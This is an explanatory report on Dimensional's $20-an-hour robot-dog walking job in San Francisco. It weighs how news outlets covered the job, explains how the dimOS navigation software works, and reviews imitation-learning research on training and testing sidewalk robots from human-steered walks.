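# Paid robot-dog walkers in San Francisco: the job, the data and what it shows about AI control of robots

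## The advertisement and what the news reports establish

In October 2026 Dimensional, a software startup in San Francisco, advertised for people to walk robot dogs through the city for $20 an hour. A robot dog is a four-legged walking robot, which engineers also call a quadruped. The walkers steered the robots along public sidewalks while cameras and other sensors on the robots recorded the surroundings. The walks were part of Dimensional's work on an operating system through which AI programs could control robots.

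Kashmir Hill reported the story in The New York Times on 27 October 2026, and the Argentine newspaper La Nación carried the article in Spanish. Nearly all other published coverage of the walks is based on Hill's reporting. The story is a curiosity, and most outlets ran it as one, but the company's founder, Stash Pomichter, also drew a conclusion from the exercise. He told the Times that AI agents "are still very bad at controlling hardware". Assessing that claim requires first establishing who walked which robot, where, and who vouches for it.

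### The job

Dimensional posted the notice earlier that month in Bay Area Jobs, a Facebook group. It offered $20 an hour for walks of four to six hours, or $80 to $120 a shift, and required no experience with robots. The hourly rate is about the same as for walking a live dog, according to *时薪20美元遛机器狗，这家美企要给宇树机器人装AI智能体* (2026), a close retelling of Hill's article by the Chinese news portal ifeng (凤凰网). Compton's Fox Business report, *San Francisco startup offered $20 an hour to walk robot dogs* (2026), describes the task as operating the robots on "outdoor testing routes".

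Two reports in other languages give more of the terms. *$20 в час за прогулку с роботом* (Воробьева, 2026), in the Ukrainian outlet Focus, quotes the advertisement as promising an immediate start, payment after every completed shift and paid training. *三藩市某初創公司時薪20美元請人遛機械狗* (Wang, 2026), in the Chinese-language newspaper Sing Tao, lists the same pay and training terms.

The advertisement's one physical requirement was that applicants be comfortable with "safely handling equipment weighing about 33 pounds" (quoted in Slabbekoorn, 2026, *The Future Of Human Jobs Is Grim*). The robots sometimes overheated or stopped, and the walker then had to carry the machine back to Dimensional's office in San Francisco's Dogpatch neighborhood. The surrounding reporting mentions the overheating but the quoted words do not, so it is unclear whether Dimensional warned applicants about it in the notice.

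The post received a few comments and has since disappeared from the group. In one, a mother wrote that her son was interested and could start right away. Воробьева's account ends there, but 凤凰网 adds that the mother later said her son never took the job.

### The company

Pomichter, 26, founded Dimensional. Maxwell (2026) reports in *SF Startup Behind ‘Robot-Dog Walkers Wanted’ Ad Gets Visit, Threatening Texts* that he had co-founded a health technology company at 14. Dimensional's public code repository dates from 19 October 2024, according to the open-source catalogue Ecosyste.ms, so the software project was about two years old when the company advertised for walkers.

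Dimensional buys its robots from other companies. Pomichter told the Times that it has bought 50 humanoids and over 100 robot dogs from American, Chinese and German makers. He is the only source for these numbers, but Воробьева and Wang both repeat them as fact without attributing them to him. The numbers also don't show how many of the robots have been taken for a walk.

He says he wants people to be able to tell a robot to move a heavy box the way they already tell an online assistant, such as Meta's Muse, to run an errand on the web. He also has in mind robots for factories, data centers, construction sites and guard duty.

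### The machine

The robots on the sidewalks came from Unitree, a Chinese manufacturer, and cost about $2,000 each. That equals 100 hours of a walker's pay, or 17 to 25 shifts. It is also very cheap for a robot dog. The Fortune article *Robot dogs priced at $300,000 a piece* (Angelo, 2026) describes the ones that now guard some large American data centers. Unitree's robots come ready to steer with a handheld controller or a phone app, so Dimensional needed no software of its own for a person to control one.

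Because a person was steering the robot when it overheated, the overheating reflects a problem with the hardware or the length of the walk. It is not evidence about the skill of an AI program, although several of the lighter retellings conflate the two.

None of the reports names the Unitree model. It is probably a Go2, though this is an inference and the version is unknown. Dimensional runs a grant program that gives developers a free robot dog, which Slabbekoorn identifies as a Go2. On PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python software, Dimensional lists the Go2, in its "pro" and "air" versions, as the only quadruped with stable support. It labels the only other quadruped on the list, Unitree's B1, "experimental". *Robot dogs were supposed to help humans* (Vargas, 2026), which Digital Trends published on the same day as Hill's article, has a picture whose file name contains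 "GO2", though that shows only which photograph an editor chose.

The same gap leaves the robots' specifications uncertain. The advertisement gives 33 pounds as the weight of the "equipment". Wang and others take this to be the weight of the robot, which is a natural reading, but the figure could include an extra battery or added sensors. The reports mention only cameras and sensors among the things the robots carried. No report gives a running time per battery charge, so it is unclear how the robots were used through shifts of four to six hours. Walkers may have swapped batteries on the way, returned to the office to recharge, or spent part of the shift standing still. A manufacturer's data sheet cannot resolve these questions until someone confirms the model, version and load of the robots in Dogpatch.

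### What the technical words mean

In teleoperation, a person steers a robot with a controller or an app. The operator can be a few steps away, as Dimensional's walkers were, or on another continent. 凤凰网 mentions a robot dog that patrols an apartment complex in Atlanta while an operator takes part from the Philippines.

An AI agent, in this setting, is a language model that chooses an action, carries it out, and then chooses the next one. On the web its actions are things like opening a page or sending a message. With a robot, the agent calls the machine's functions: go forward, turn left, report what the camera sees. Pomichter has one at work in his own office. He gave a robot dog written instructions that began by calling it the best police dog in the world, and told it to follow anyone who came in after midnight. When it finds somebody it sends him a text message, and he looks at the security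 footage to see whether the visitor is a burglar or an employee working late. (Slabbekoorn supposes that Dimensional's robots walk and patrol only with a human handler. On Pomichter's account, at least indoors, that is wrong.)

Pomichter described what the walkers produced as ground truth, a term for data that engineers treat as the correct answer. For a map, that might be the surveyed position of a curb, and for steering, the path that a sensible person took around a parked scooter. The term is ambiguous because a correct answer can serve two different purposes.

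Suppose a walker steers a robot along six blocks, and the company saves the camera footage and every controller command. Engineers can use the recording as training data. They give a model the footage, compare the commands it proposes with the walker's, and adjust the model to reduce the difference. Over many recordings, the model comes to steer more like the walkers. Engineers can also use the recording as a test baseline, without training the model on it. They send an AI agent along the same six blocks and compare how long each trip took, how often the robot stopped, and how often somebody had to step in. A company can do both, but it should use separate recordings for each, because testing a model on walks it trained on would overstate its ability.

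Most accounts say Dimensional used the walks for training. Fox Business says so in its headline, Wang says the robots collect data to train AI, and Slabbekoorn groups the walkers with workers who rate chatbot answers. Maxwell also writes that the company uses the walks to teach its robots to navigate, but explains more specifically that the human-steered walks supplied a baseline for comparison with movements directed by an AI. 凤凰网 likewise begins with the need to improve the robots' navigation, then reports a comparison between walks controlled by humans and walks controlled by an agent.

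Pomichter's quoted words fit the comparison better than training as the purpose of the walks. He called them an "experiment" and reported a finding about agents, without mentioning a better model. Nothing he said rules out training, but the evidence for it is mostly reporters' summaries of what the data was for, while the comparison is supported by a described procedure and a result, however thin.

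### Who vouches for what

The advertisement is the most reliable part of the record because its terms don't depend on anyone's memory. It was public, and both 凤凰网 and Slabbekoorn reproduce an image of it, which Slabbekoorn credits to the Times.

The evidence that the walks took place is nearly as strong. A resident who saw someone out with a mechanical "pet" gave the Times a video, and Pomichter described the walks in an interview. Hill also saw one of the threatening text messages that a man sent to a Dimensional employee. None of the retellings mentions Hill going along on a walk or watching an agent steer, so Pomichter is the only public source for the comparison between human and AI control. He has a stake in the subject, but a founder who sells the idea of AI-run robots gains little by announcing that AI runs them badly, so his remark is somewhat more believable than his inventory figures.

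The only evidence from before the advertisement is a post on X from 6 June 2026, in which Ruthwik Dasyam wrote that San Francisco was full of robotic dogs and that people at Dimensional were "mapping all over San Francisco". If that is accurate, the company had robots on the streets four months before it posted in Bay Area Jobs, and was using them for mapping, which is neither of the two purposes above. Dasyam does not identify the people involved or mention pay, so they could be Dimensional's own engineers.

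Retellings began to appear within hours and vary considerably in quality. 凤凰网 published its long version on the morning of 28 October, Beijing time. Compton's report for Fox Business came out later that day. Wang's report summarizes the Fox Business one, so it is two steps removed from Hill. Mathrubhumi's *റോബോട്ട് നായകൾക്കൊപ്പം നടക്കണം* (2026), a Malayalam-language article from India, went online on 1 November with an invitation to "apply today" in its summary, days after 凤凰网 reported that the post was gone.

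The most vivid detail, that robots stopped in the middle of a street, has the weakest source. On 28 October, the website of a Houston radio station, 94.5 The Buzz (2026), described robots stopping in the middle of a busy street. On 3 November, Mara (2026), in *San Francisco Startup Pays $20 an Hour to Walk Robot Dogs*, wrote for the Green Bay station WIXX that the machines could freeze halfway across a crosswalk. Neither Maxwell nor 凤凰网 mentions this, and Воробьева and Wang report that robots stopped but don't say where. The two radio items link to the same post by Dasyam and the same Times image, so they probably drew on common material and should not count as independent sources. Robots apparently did stop on walks, but the crosswalk detail may come from Hill's article or may have been added by a scriptwriter for fun, so it is a poor basis for an argument about road safety.

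Mara also reports that a first round of applications had closed and that Dimensional hinted at more shifts as its trials expand. These details appear nowhere else, and Mara cites only the Times. If true, they would make the walks a continuing program.

### What nobody has reported

No account quotes a walker or gives the number of people Dimensional hired or the hours they walked. The only known applicant is the commenter's son, who stayed home.

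The routes are also unclear. Compton's "outdoor testing routes" become "open routes" in Воробьева's Russian and "designated" outdoor routes in Wang's Chinese. The word "designated" is the only evidence of whether the company or the walkers chose the streets. This matters for a comparison with an AI agent, because two trips are hard to compare if the person wandered instead of following the same blocks as the agent. The robots were certainly in Dogpatch in October, but how far beyond it they went is unknown. Slabbekoorn's description of the area as a "suburban enclave" can be disregarded, since Dogpatch is within the city.

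The news reports don't say whether Dimensional hired the walkers as employees or as independent contractors, though payment after each shift sounds like casual work. They also don't say who would have paid if a walker had hurt their back carrying the 33-pound robot home, or what the paid training covered.

Coverage appears to end with Slabbekoorn's article of 9 November, which contains no new reporting on the walks, so Hill's article remains the only original journalism on the subject. Hill's central comparison has no published numbers. The reports do not state how many trips an agent steered, which AI model it used, whether those trips took place on public sidewalks or somewhere safer, or by what measure Pomichter judged the agents "very bad".

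## What Dimensional's published software shows about the purpose of the walks

News reports differ on whether Dimensional used the walks to train its software or to test it. The code and documentation the company has published for that software, dimOS, fit testing and mapping better than training. The route planner searches a map and does not learn from examples, and several of the project's automatic checks run on recorded sensor data. Dimensional may also have unpublished software.

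### The parts of dimOS

dimOS consists of modules, small programs that each do one job, such as reading the camera or building a map. Modules exchange streams, which are continuous flows of messages of a declared type. In the sample code in Dimensional's *The Agentive Operating System for Physical Space*, the page for the newest release, one module receives velocity commands and sends out a camera image every 0.2 seconds, and another prints the size of each image. A blueprint lists the modules for a task and connects each output to the input with the same name and type.

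RoboUniversity's *What is DimOS?*, part of an outside course on Unitree's G1 humanoid, explains that a mapping module works the same whether its laser scanner is on a humanoid or a robot dog. Similarly, a module that receives velocity commands handles them the same way whether they come from a route planner or a person, which makes it easy to switch between a walker and an AI agent.

Other modules plan routes or keep a record of what the robot has seen and where, which Dimensional calls spatial memory. An AI agent calls functions that the modules provide. OpenMind's *Motion Planning Unitree Go2* describes a similar project, OM1, which turns laser readings from the same kind of robot dog into ordinary sentences so that language models can direct it.

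### How finished the software is

Dimensional labels the newest version, 0.0.15, a "Pre-Release Beta". Its files were signed on 27 October 2026, the day Hill's article appeared. The company rates its support for each machine as stable, beta, alpha or experimental. The Go2, probably the model on the sidewalks, is the only one rated stable. Unitree's G1 humanoid and two robot arms, the xArm and the AgileX Piper, are in beta, and drones are in alpha. Only the B1 and a force sensor are still experimental. Dimensional's *The Agentive Operating System for Generalist Robotics* describes version 0.0.10, in which the arms and drones were experimental too.

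In an invitation to a company event in San Francisco, Dimensional goes much further, describing dimOS as "already shipping in hotels, data centers, construction sites, and industrial deployments". This is weak evidence of commercial use, because the invitation names no customer, "shipping" could mean anything from a paid fleet to a trial with one robot, and Dimensional still calls the software a beta. 凤凰网, by contrast, lists data centers and construction sites among the company's goals. Its example of a robot dog already on guard, at the apartment complex in Atlanta, has no stated link to Dimensional. RoboUniversity's course shows that people outside the company use dimOS, but for teaching.

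### From a sentence to a step

A user can type an instruction such as "go to the corner and wait" into dimOS, which passes it to a language model. Dimensional's guide for AI coding assistants lists OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model in the standard Go2 setup, and the newest release also offers a setup with a model that runs locally. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the company may well have used a newer model on the street. Along with the instruction, the model receives a prompt written for the particular robot and a list of functions it may call, each described in plain English. According to the guide, the model makes up functions if it is given the wrong robot's prompt.

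One example function in the guide, `go_to`, takes a position as two numbers, x and y, so the model has to turn "the corner" into coordinates. It might find them in the spatial memory, if the robot has seen the corner before, or estimate them from the camera image. The function passes the position to the route planner and returns the word "Navigating" to the model without waiting for the robot to arrive.

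*Go2 Non-ROS Navigation* explains how dimOS makes the map that its planner uses. (ROS, the Robot Operating System, is a widely used framework that dimOS doesn't use here.) Unitree's software delivers readings from the robot's lidar, or laser scanner, as a grid of 5-centimeter cubes, which dimOS adds to a three-dimensional map. Where a new reading covers an area already on the map, dimOS first erases everything there, at every height, so a pedestrian who has walked on disappears from the map.

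dimOS then flattens the map into a two-dimensional grid and gives each cell a cost according to how sharply the surface rises there. Flat ground costs 0, a rise of about 7.5 centimeters costs 50, and a rise of 15 centimeters or more costs 100, which means steep or impassable. Cells that the robot has not yet observed get the value −1.

To find a path through this grid, the planner uses A* ("A star"), a standard search method. For each cell n, A* adds the cost of the best path found so far, g(n), to an estimate of the cost remaining to the goal, h(n). It always explores next the cell with the smallest sum:

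f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

The planner runs continuously, so it can change the path when somebody steps in front of the robot. It outputs a velocity command, which contains a speed in each direction and a turning rate. Unitree's locomotion controller converts that command into leg movements. On the G1, according to RoboUniversity, this controller runs on a sealed computer that controls the robot's balance a thousand times a second. The Go2 probably has a similar arrangement, since dimOS works with unmodified Go2s and sends them only velocity commands for walking. The planner signals when the robot reaches its goal. The robot then waits, unless the language model calls another function.

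| Layer | Its part in "go to the corner and wait" | Supplier | With a walker at the joystick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Chooses the function and the destination | Outside company, such as OpenAI | Walker replaces it |
| Functions and spatial memory | Help locate the corner and pass it on as a goal | dimOS | Walker replaces them |
| Map and route planner | Find a path and send velocity commands | dimOS | Walker replaces them |
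| Locomotion controller | Moves the legs and keeps the balance | Unitree | Still runs |

A language model can also bypass the planner. Another example function in the guide, `move`, takes a speed and a duration, so a call with 0.5 meters per second and 2 seconds should move the robot one meter forward. The example does not check for obstacles. The newest release features `move_to` instead, with a target half a meter ahead. Pomichter's verdict on agents would mean something quite different for an agent that sets speeds itself than for one that only chooses destinations, and it is unclear from the news reports which kind he tried.

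### What a walker replaces

How much of this software a walker replaces depends on how the walker steers. *Harden Go2 LAN teleop/browser setup*, a proposed change to dimOS, covers steering from a phone or a Quest headset. Those commands enter dimOS as the same kind of velocity command that the planner sends. The newest release also has a remote steering service, dimTELE, which shows the operator the camera view and a small map in a web browser. The operator can drive the robot or click on a destination. An operator who clicks on a destination replaces only the language model, because the planner still finds the way. If the walkers used Unitree's handheld controller, their commands may have gone straight to the robot without passing through dimOS.

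A trial of walkers against agents therefore compares a person with several pieces of software, and a bad result does not show which piece failed. For example, the robot could end up in the wrong place even if the language model picked the right corner.

The project's documentation describes one likely cause, which is that errors build up in the robot's estimate of its position. dimOS takes this estimate from the Go2's odometry, which tracks the robot's own movement, and lacks proper loop closure, the technique of correcting the estimate when the robot recognizes a place it has passed before. A heading error of one degree puts the estimated position about 1.7 meters off after 100 meters, more than half the width of a three-meter sidewalk. *Go2 Non-ROS Navigation* says that the robot navigates reliably in spaces of 500 square meters, but "you won't go down the street to a super market". The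 tested area equals a square about 22 meters on a side. The document is undated, and Dimensional may have improved the software since, but a robot with this problem would perform badly on a long walk whichever language model controlled it.

The cost grid reflects only the shape of the ground, so outdoors a flat bike lane gets the same value as a flat sidewalk, and a red light does not appear at all. An ordinary American curb is about 15 centimeters high, which is the threshold for "impassable". That might keep the robot out of the road in the middle of a block, but not at a curb ramp. Another module, or the agent looking through the camera, would have to distinguish the sidewalk from the road and notice traffic lights, as a human walker does without thinking.

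Walkers also carried the robot home when it stopped, which no software module can do. dimTELE works over a cellular connection, so in principle an employee could drive a robot around Dogpatch from a desk. If dimTELE already worked in early October, paying people to go along suggests that Dimensional expected the robots to need physical help.

### The robot dog that guards the office

The robot "police dog" that texts Pomichter about midnight visitors works in much easier conditions. It patrols Dimensional's office, which 凤凰网 describes as a warehouse-like space. There is no traffic there, and the robot can learn the layout in advance.

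The language model may do very little of the patrolling. dimOS has a function called `start_patrol`, which a model needs to call only once. Ordinary software then chooses the destinations. It records where the robot has recently been, samples a few free spots elsewhere, plans a path to each, and picks the one whose path would cover the most new ground. The records expire, so the robot eventually returns to places it has visited. According to the documentation, which includes the trace of a 26-minute patrol, the robot must explore the area beforehand. Pomichter's guard dog plausibly works this way, but that is an inference, because he does not name the functions he used.

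Pomichter still makes the difficult judgment, whether a visitor belongs there, using the security footage. This matches what he told the Times about the walks, that humans still have to be involved. It also shows how an agent can be useful on a robot while doing hardly any of the steering.

### What a recorded walk would contain

dimOS can run on a recording in place of a robot. One command in the newest release downloads about 75 megabytes of data from a Go2 session and feeds it to the mapping and planning modules as if the robot were walking at that moment. Another, which Dimensional labels a "temporal memory replay", uses a recording called `go2_bigoffice`.

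In April, project contributor leshy (2026) proposed a recorder in *Feat/memory2 svgvis2* that saves every stream connected to it in a database. Each entry can include a time and the robot's position and orientation. An automatic code review found that this version of the recorder would crash on startup, but the replay option from the same proposal has since appeared in a release. In May, leshy (2026) proposed a fuller tool in *Ivan/record replay wrap* for jumping to any point in a recording and trimming it. During replay, it would switch off any module whose output the recording already contains, so that recorded camera images could replace live ones while the planner ran as usual. An automatic review judged that proposal not ready to merge, so it is better evidence of what the developers wanted than of what they had in October.

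A recorded walk almost certainly includes camera images, because 凤凰网 reports that the robot's cameras and sensors recorded the whole outing. dimOS normally handles lidar readings, timestamps and poses, so the walks probably produced those too, though no source confirms that Dimensional used dimOS to record the walks.

The recordings are less certain to include the walkers' commands. dimOS could have saved them if the walkers steered through its phone page or dimTELE, but if they used Unitree's controller, the recording might show only how the robot moved. It would also make sense to log the intended route and each time the walker had to rescue the robot, but this is a guess. Satellite positions would help correct the drift, although the Go2 navigation document does not mention them. The list of modules in leshy's April proposal includes functions for Google Maps, so somebody on the project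 has at least thought about outdoor destinations.

### Testing, mapping or training

Testing is the best-documented use. In April, leshy proposed changes to existing tests for map building, the cost grid and spatial memory. These tests run on recorded data, so an engineer can change the mapping code, replay an old session and see whether the map improves or gets worse. Long sidewalk recordings would be a valuable addition because they would reveal drift that may not show up in recordings from a single office. Testing also fits the "outdoor testing routes" in Compton's account of the advertisement and Dasyam's remark in June about people from Dimensional mapping the city.

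However, Dimensional could not have made the comparison Pomichter described by replaying recordings alone. If the planner would have turned left where the walker turned right, the recording still follows the right turn, so it can't show where the left turn would have led. To compare whole walks, Dimensional also had to send out a robot controlled by an agent.

The published code gives less support to the idea that the walks are for training a model. A* and the height rule do not learn from recorded steering, though engineers could adjust the planner's settings by hand after watching a walker. None of the commands that Dimensional features for version 0.0.15 trains a model. But Dimensional's *Member of Operations Staff* (2026), a job advertisement from May, describes the company's platform as an architecture "for training and deploying robotic intelligence at scale". Training is therefore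 at least part of the plan, and the company could be developing a steering model in private. Such a model would need the walkers' commands, or a good reconstruction of them from the robot's movements.

Whether the walks count as "ground truth" also depends on what data the company saved. If the recorded positions come from odometry that drifts, they need correction from another source before they can serve as a reference for a map. Drift does not affect the record of how the walker reacted to what was in view. When a person steers left around a parked scooter, the images still match the command, even if the map puts the scooter two meters from where it stood.

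## How human steering becomes data for a robot: theory and navigation studies

Dimensional has not published how it uses the recordings from its walks, but several research groups have had people steer robots along sidewalks and have published what the recordings were useful for. Their results suggest that the value of a walk depends more on where the robot goes and what goes wrong than on how long the walk is.

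### Copying the walker

To train a model on a walk, engineers split the recording into pairs. Each pair contains an observation, which is what the robot's sensors picked up at one moment, and an action, which is what the walker had the robot do next. A model that chooses actions from observations is called a policy. Training a policy on these pairs is called behavioral cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning.

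Training reduces a number called the loss, which measures how far the policy is from the walker. He, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Sidewalk Autopilot from Multi-Scale Imitation with Corrective Behavior Expansion*, describe an autopilot for delivery robots named MIMIC and start from a standard loss:

L(θ) = average of −log π_θ(a | o) over all recorded pairs (o, a)

Here π_θ(a | o) is the probability that the policy gives to the action a that the person chose on seeing o, and θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers. A pair contributes about 0.1 if that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 if it is 0.01, so confident mistakes add much more to the total. For policies that output a single command instead of probabilities, engineers often use the squared difference between the policy's command and the person's.

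The action can be a path instead of a joystick position. MIMIC predicts the robot's path over the next eight seconds, and the path the robot actually took serves as the correct answer. Dimensional could do the same even if it did not save the walkers' commands, because drift in the position estimate matters little over a few seconds.

### Why small errors grow

The loss covers only situations the walkers encountered. Once the policy is steering, its own commands determine what the cameras record next. If the robot passes a parked scooter 20 centimeters closer than any walker did, the view differs slightly from the training data, and the next command is more likely to be wrong. The robot may end up right up against a fence, a position no walker ever steered it into.

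Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out the classic bound on this damage. Suppose that the policy differs from the expert with probability ε, averaged over the situations the expert encountered, and that each step costs between 0 and 1. Over T steps,

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + T²ε

where J(π) is the policy's expected total cost and J(π*) is the expert's. The chance of a first mistake somewhere in the T steps is at most Tε, and that mistake can spoil up to T steps, which gives the square.

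If a policy differs from the walker in one step out of 10,000 and issues ten commands a second, the bound allows 36 bad steps in a one-minute trip (T = 600) and 3,600 in a ten-minute trip (T = 6,000), which is more than half the trip. This is a worst case, and a robot that strays toward a hedge will often stray back. But Ross and colleagues point out that on some tasks the number of bad steps does grow with the square of the total number of steps.

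Their remedy is DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The policy steers, the expert supplies the right action for each situation the policy got into, and the engineers add these pairs to the old ones and train again. After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies satisfies

J(π) ≤ J(π*) + uTε_N + a constant

Here ε_N is the lowest error that any single policy can reach on the situations from all the rounds, and u is the largest number of bad steps that one wrong action can lead to if the expert takes over right after it. The number of bad steps now grows in proportion to T, provided the expert can recover quickly. If a mistake leads to ten bad steps and the error is still one in 10,000, the ten-minute trip has about 6 bad steps, plus the constant, instead of 3,600. For a robot that has stepped off a curb into traffic, u could be much larger.

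The researchers tried this in a racing game, Super Tux Kart, on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off. A person drove laps that yielded about 1,000 pairs each. A policy trained only on these laps did not improve with more of them, because they were nearly all alike and none showed how to get back from the edge. After five rounds of DAgger, the policy almost never fell, and after 15 it did not fall at all. In a second test, on Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. A policy that copied it often got stuck against obstacles because it had no example of getting away from one.

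The original form of DAgger is awkward on a sidewalk because the expert has to give commands that the robot does not follow. A common variant lets the policy steer until a person sees trouble and takes over, and then trains on the takeovers. In *From Imitation to Alignment*, He, Liu and colleagues (2026) used takeovers to improve a policy named FlowPilot. They first trained it on 300 hours of recordings from 281 sidewalk robots that people steered remotely, then on about 13,000 frames from real-world takeovers, which would be about 11 minutes at the main recordings' rate of 20 frames a second.

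Each takeover provided a preferred action, the operator's, and a rejected one, the policy's. The second round of training made the policy favor actions like the operator's over its own, while a penalty kept it from moving too far from what it had already learned. The group then tested it on a wheeled robot and a robot dog, over 16 real routes totaling 2.8 kilometers. The share of the distance under human control fell from 2.0% to 1.2%, and takeovers per kilometer fell by 52%. If the robots covered each route once, the distance under human control fell from 56 meters to 34, so the result is promising but rests on very little driving. The figures also combine the two robots, so they do not show how well the robot dog did.

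Corrections can also make a policy worse. In simulation, FlowPilot's success rate fell from 42% to 31% after the same group trained it on 46,000 frames of corrections with HG-DAgger, an existing takeover method. Collisions fell from 43% of trials to 24%, but the share of trials in which the robot left the sidewalk rose from 1% to 30%. With the group's own method, the same number of frames raised the success rate to 55%.

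According to the published accounts, Dimensional's walkers steered the robot dogs themselves, which produces the same kind of data as the person's kart laps. The company would probably learn more per hour by letting an agent or a trained policy steer and paying the walker to take over when necessary. Pomichter's comparison included walks that an agent controlled. If somebody had to step in during those walks, the recordings of them may be the most useful the company has.

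### What one shift yields

A five-hour shift at $20 an hour costs $100 in wages. If the robot records throughout and the company keeps ten samples a second, the shift yields 5 × 3,600 × 10 = 180,000 pairs, or 1,800 per dollar. If the robot walks at 1 meter per second for half the shift and stands still for the rest, it covers 2.5 × 3,600 = 9,000 meters, at about $11 per kilometer. These figures exclude the cost of the robot and of the staff who look after it.

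Most of those pairs are nearly useless for training. Half of them show a robot standing still, and in the other half the robot moves only 10 centimeters between images. If the walker meets a blocked curb once per kilometer and needs ten seconds to get around it, the nine encounters produce 900 pairs, or 0.5% of the total. A policy that failed at every blocked curb but copied the walker perfectly everywhere else would match 99.5% of the recording, and a person would still have to rescue the robot nine times. Adding 180,000 ordinary pairs would raise the match to 99.75% without making the robot any better. Recording nine more blocked curbs would take 90 seconds and double the number of examples of the situation where the policy fails.

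Real recordings are just as unbalanced. For *CityWalker*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2024) steered a Unitree robot dog around New York City. Turns made up 8% of the samples, road crossings 12%, detours 12%, people close by 6% and crowds 7%, while the other 55% fell into none of these categories. In *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments*, Suomela, Takahata and colleagues (2026) found that, with the ordinary squared loss, this kind of imbalance led their robots to drive straight ahead unless they were about to hit something. They corrected this by giving the sharpest turns ten times the weight of straight driving.

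Prajapati, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test in *Universal Navigation Interface*, using recordings they made of people moving through three American cities. They removed the 5.73% of training examples in which the person stood almost still, then compared the resulting model with one trained after the same number of examples had been removed at random. The model trained without the pauses had 68% higher error during pauses (0.336 meters against 0.200), but nearly the same error during motion.

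Pauses are a particular problem for Dimensional because some of its robots stopped when they overheated. An overheated robot and one waiting at a red light both have a speed of zero, so unless somebody labels the stops, a policy could learn to halt for no visible reason. Suomela and colleagues avoided this by deleting every segment in which the robot was stationary, but that also removes the examples of a person stopping the robot for a good reason.

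### The walk as a test baseline

A company can test a policy or an agent against a recorded walk in two ways. In an open-loop test, the software receives the recorded images and proposes a path, but no robot moves. In a closed-loop test, the software steers a real or simulated robot and must continue from wherever that takes the robot.

A common open-loop measure is average displacement error. If the software predicts positions p̂₁ to p̂_H for the next H moments and the walker's robot was really at p₁ to p_H, then

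ADE = (|p̂₁ − p₁| + … + |p̂_H − p_H|) / H

A predicted path that starts to veer toward the road may lie closer to the walker's path than one that goes the right way too fast, so a low distance error does not always mean a good plan. CityWalker therefore also measured orientation error, the angle between each predicted step and the real one. It used the largest angle in each prediction so that several good steps would not obscure a bad one.

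For closed-loop tests, the usual measure is how often a person has to take over or rescue the robot:

interventions per 100 meters = 100 × (number of interventions) / (meters traveled)

Tests on recorded data and tests on a real robot can give quite different impressions of the same models. On recorded sidewalk trips, MIMIC's error in predicting the robot's position one second ahead was only 3% smaller than that of CityWalker's model retrained on the same data (0.342 meters against 0.353). On a real 400-meter route, MIMIC needed 4 interventions and the retrained CityWalker model needed 11. Dimensional's replay tools allow only tests on recorded data, which could miss most of a difference like this one.

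Intervention counts depend on the rules for counting. Suomela and colleagues excluded interventions forced by outside circumstances, such as deliberate harassment of the robot, and those in which the operator yielded to a vehicle as a precaution. A nervous operator also intervenes more than a relaxed one. The human-steered walks help because they show how many of an agent's stops to attribute to the hardware.

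One shift would be enough to show that an agent is very bad. The main policy in Suomela's study needed 0.86 interventions per 100 meters in places it had never seen, which would mean about 77 over a 9-kilometer shift. Showing that an agent is good takes longer, because even one that finished such a shift without an intervention could have a true rate as high as one every 3 kilometers (the upper limit at 95% confidence, if interventions are independent). A few walks could therefore support Pomichter's verdict that agents are "still very bad," and a number would have been easy to publish with it.

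### Studies of human-steered robots

The closest early precedent for the walks is *Socially CompliAnt Navigation Dataset (SCAND)* (Karnan, Nair and colleagues, 2022), recorded at the University of Texas at Austin. Four people used a joystick to steer either a Boston Dynamics Spot, which is a robot dog, or a small wheeled robot, while walking about two meters behind it. They took the robots along sidewalks, across streets and through football crowds, and labeled each trip with the kinds of encounter it contained. The 138 trips cover 25 miles and total 8.7 hours, which is less time than two of Dimensional's five-hour shifts.

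A policy trained on the Spot recordings predicted the next ten meters of the person's path much better than move_base, a standard route planner. The Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between one path and the nearest point of the other, averaged 0.26 for the trained policy and 1.25 for the planner. In an indoor test, 14 people met the robot and rated it on a scale of 1 to 5. The trained policy scored 4.39 for consideration and 4.71 for how safe people felt, while the planner scored 2.86 and 2.89. The test covered only two simple encounters with one person at a time, and move_base was not designed to be polite. dimOS's planner wasn't either, so recordings of considerate walkers could teach a robot something that planner lacks.

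SCAND also gives some reason to doubt that one walker's path is "ground truth". Using ten seconds of data, a classifier was 74% accurate at identifying which of two people had steered along the same campus road, compared with 50% for guessing. If two careful people have recognizably different styles, an agent that departs from one walker's path has not necessarily made a mistake. A fair test would need several walkers on the same route.

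For the CityWalker study, people steered a Unitree Go1, an earlier model than the Go2, for 15 hours in New York City. The researchers used six hours of the data to fine-tune a policy they had trained on web video and the other nine to test it. They took the robot's movements from a lidar-based position estimate instead of the operator's commands. The study is the closest published match to the San Francisco walks in equipment and setting.

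Much larger collections come from people who steer over the internet. FrodoBots AI runs a game in which players drive small wheeled robots on real streets around the world. Suomela and colleagues started with about 8,000 hours of these drives and kept 4,565 after removing stationary segments and faulty data. They trained policies on different portions of this data and tested them over 125 kilometers in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana. The training data did not cover the test locations unless an experiment called for it.

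They found that the number of different training locations mattered far more than the hours of data. The failure rate fell with the number of locations N roughly as N^−0.229, so doubling the locations reduced failures by about 15%, and halving failures would take about 21 times as many locations. More hours from the same locations made almost no difference. The researchers infer that about two hours per location is enough, although they tested no amount that small.

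The study counted two drives as the same location if a chain of drives, each less than 100 meters from the next, connected them. By that definition, every walk that starts at Dimensional's office in Dogpatch would count as the same location. If the finding carries over from cheap wheeled robots to robot dogs, a second shift from the same office would add little to a policy meant for other cities, and the company would do better to take the robot somewhere new before starting the walk. The walkers may have roamed more widely than the FrodoBots players, who mostly repeated one route per place, which would weaken this conclusion.

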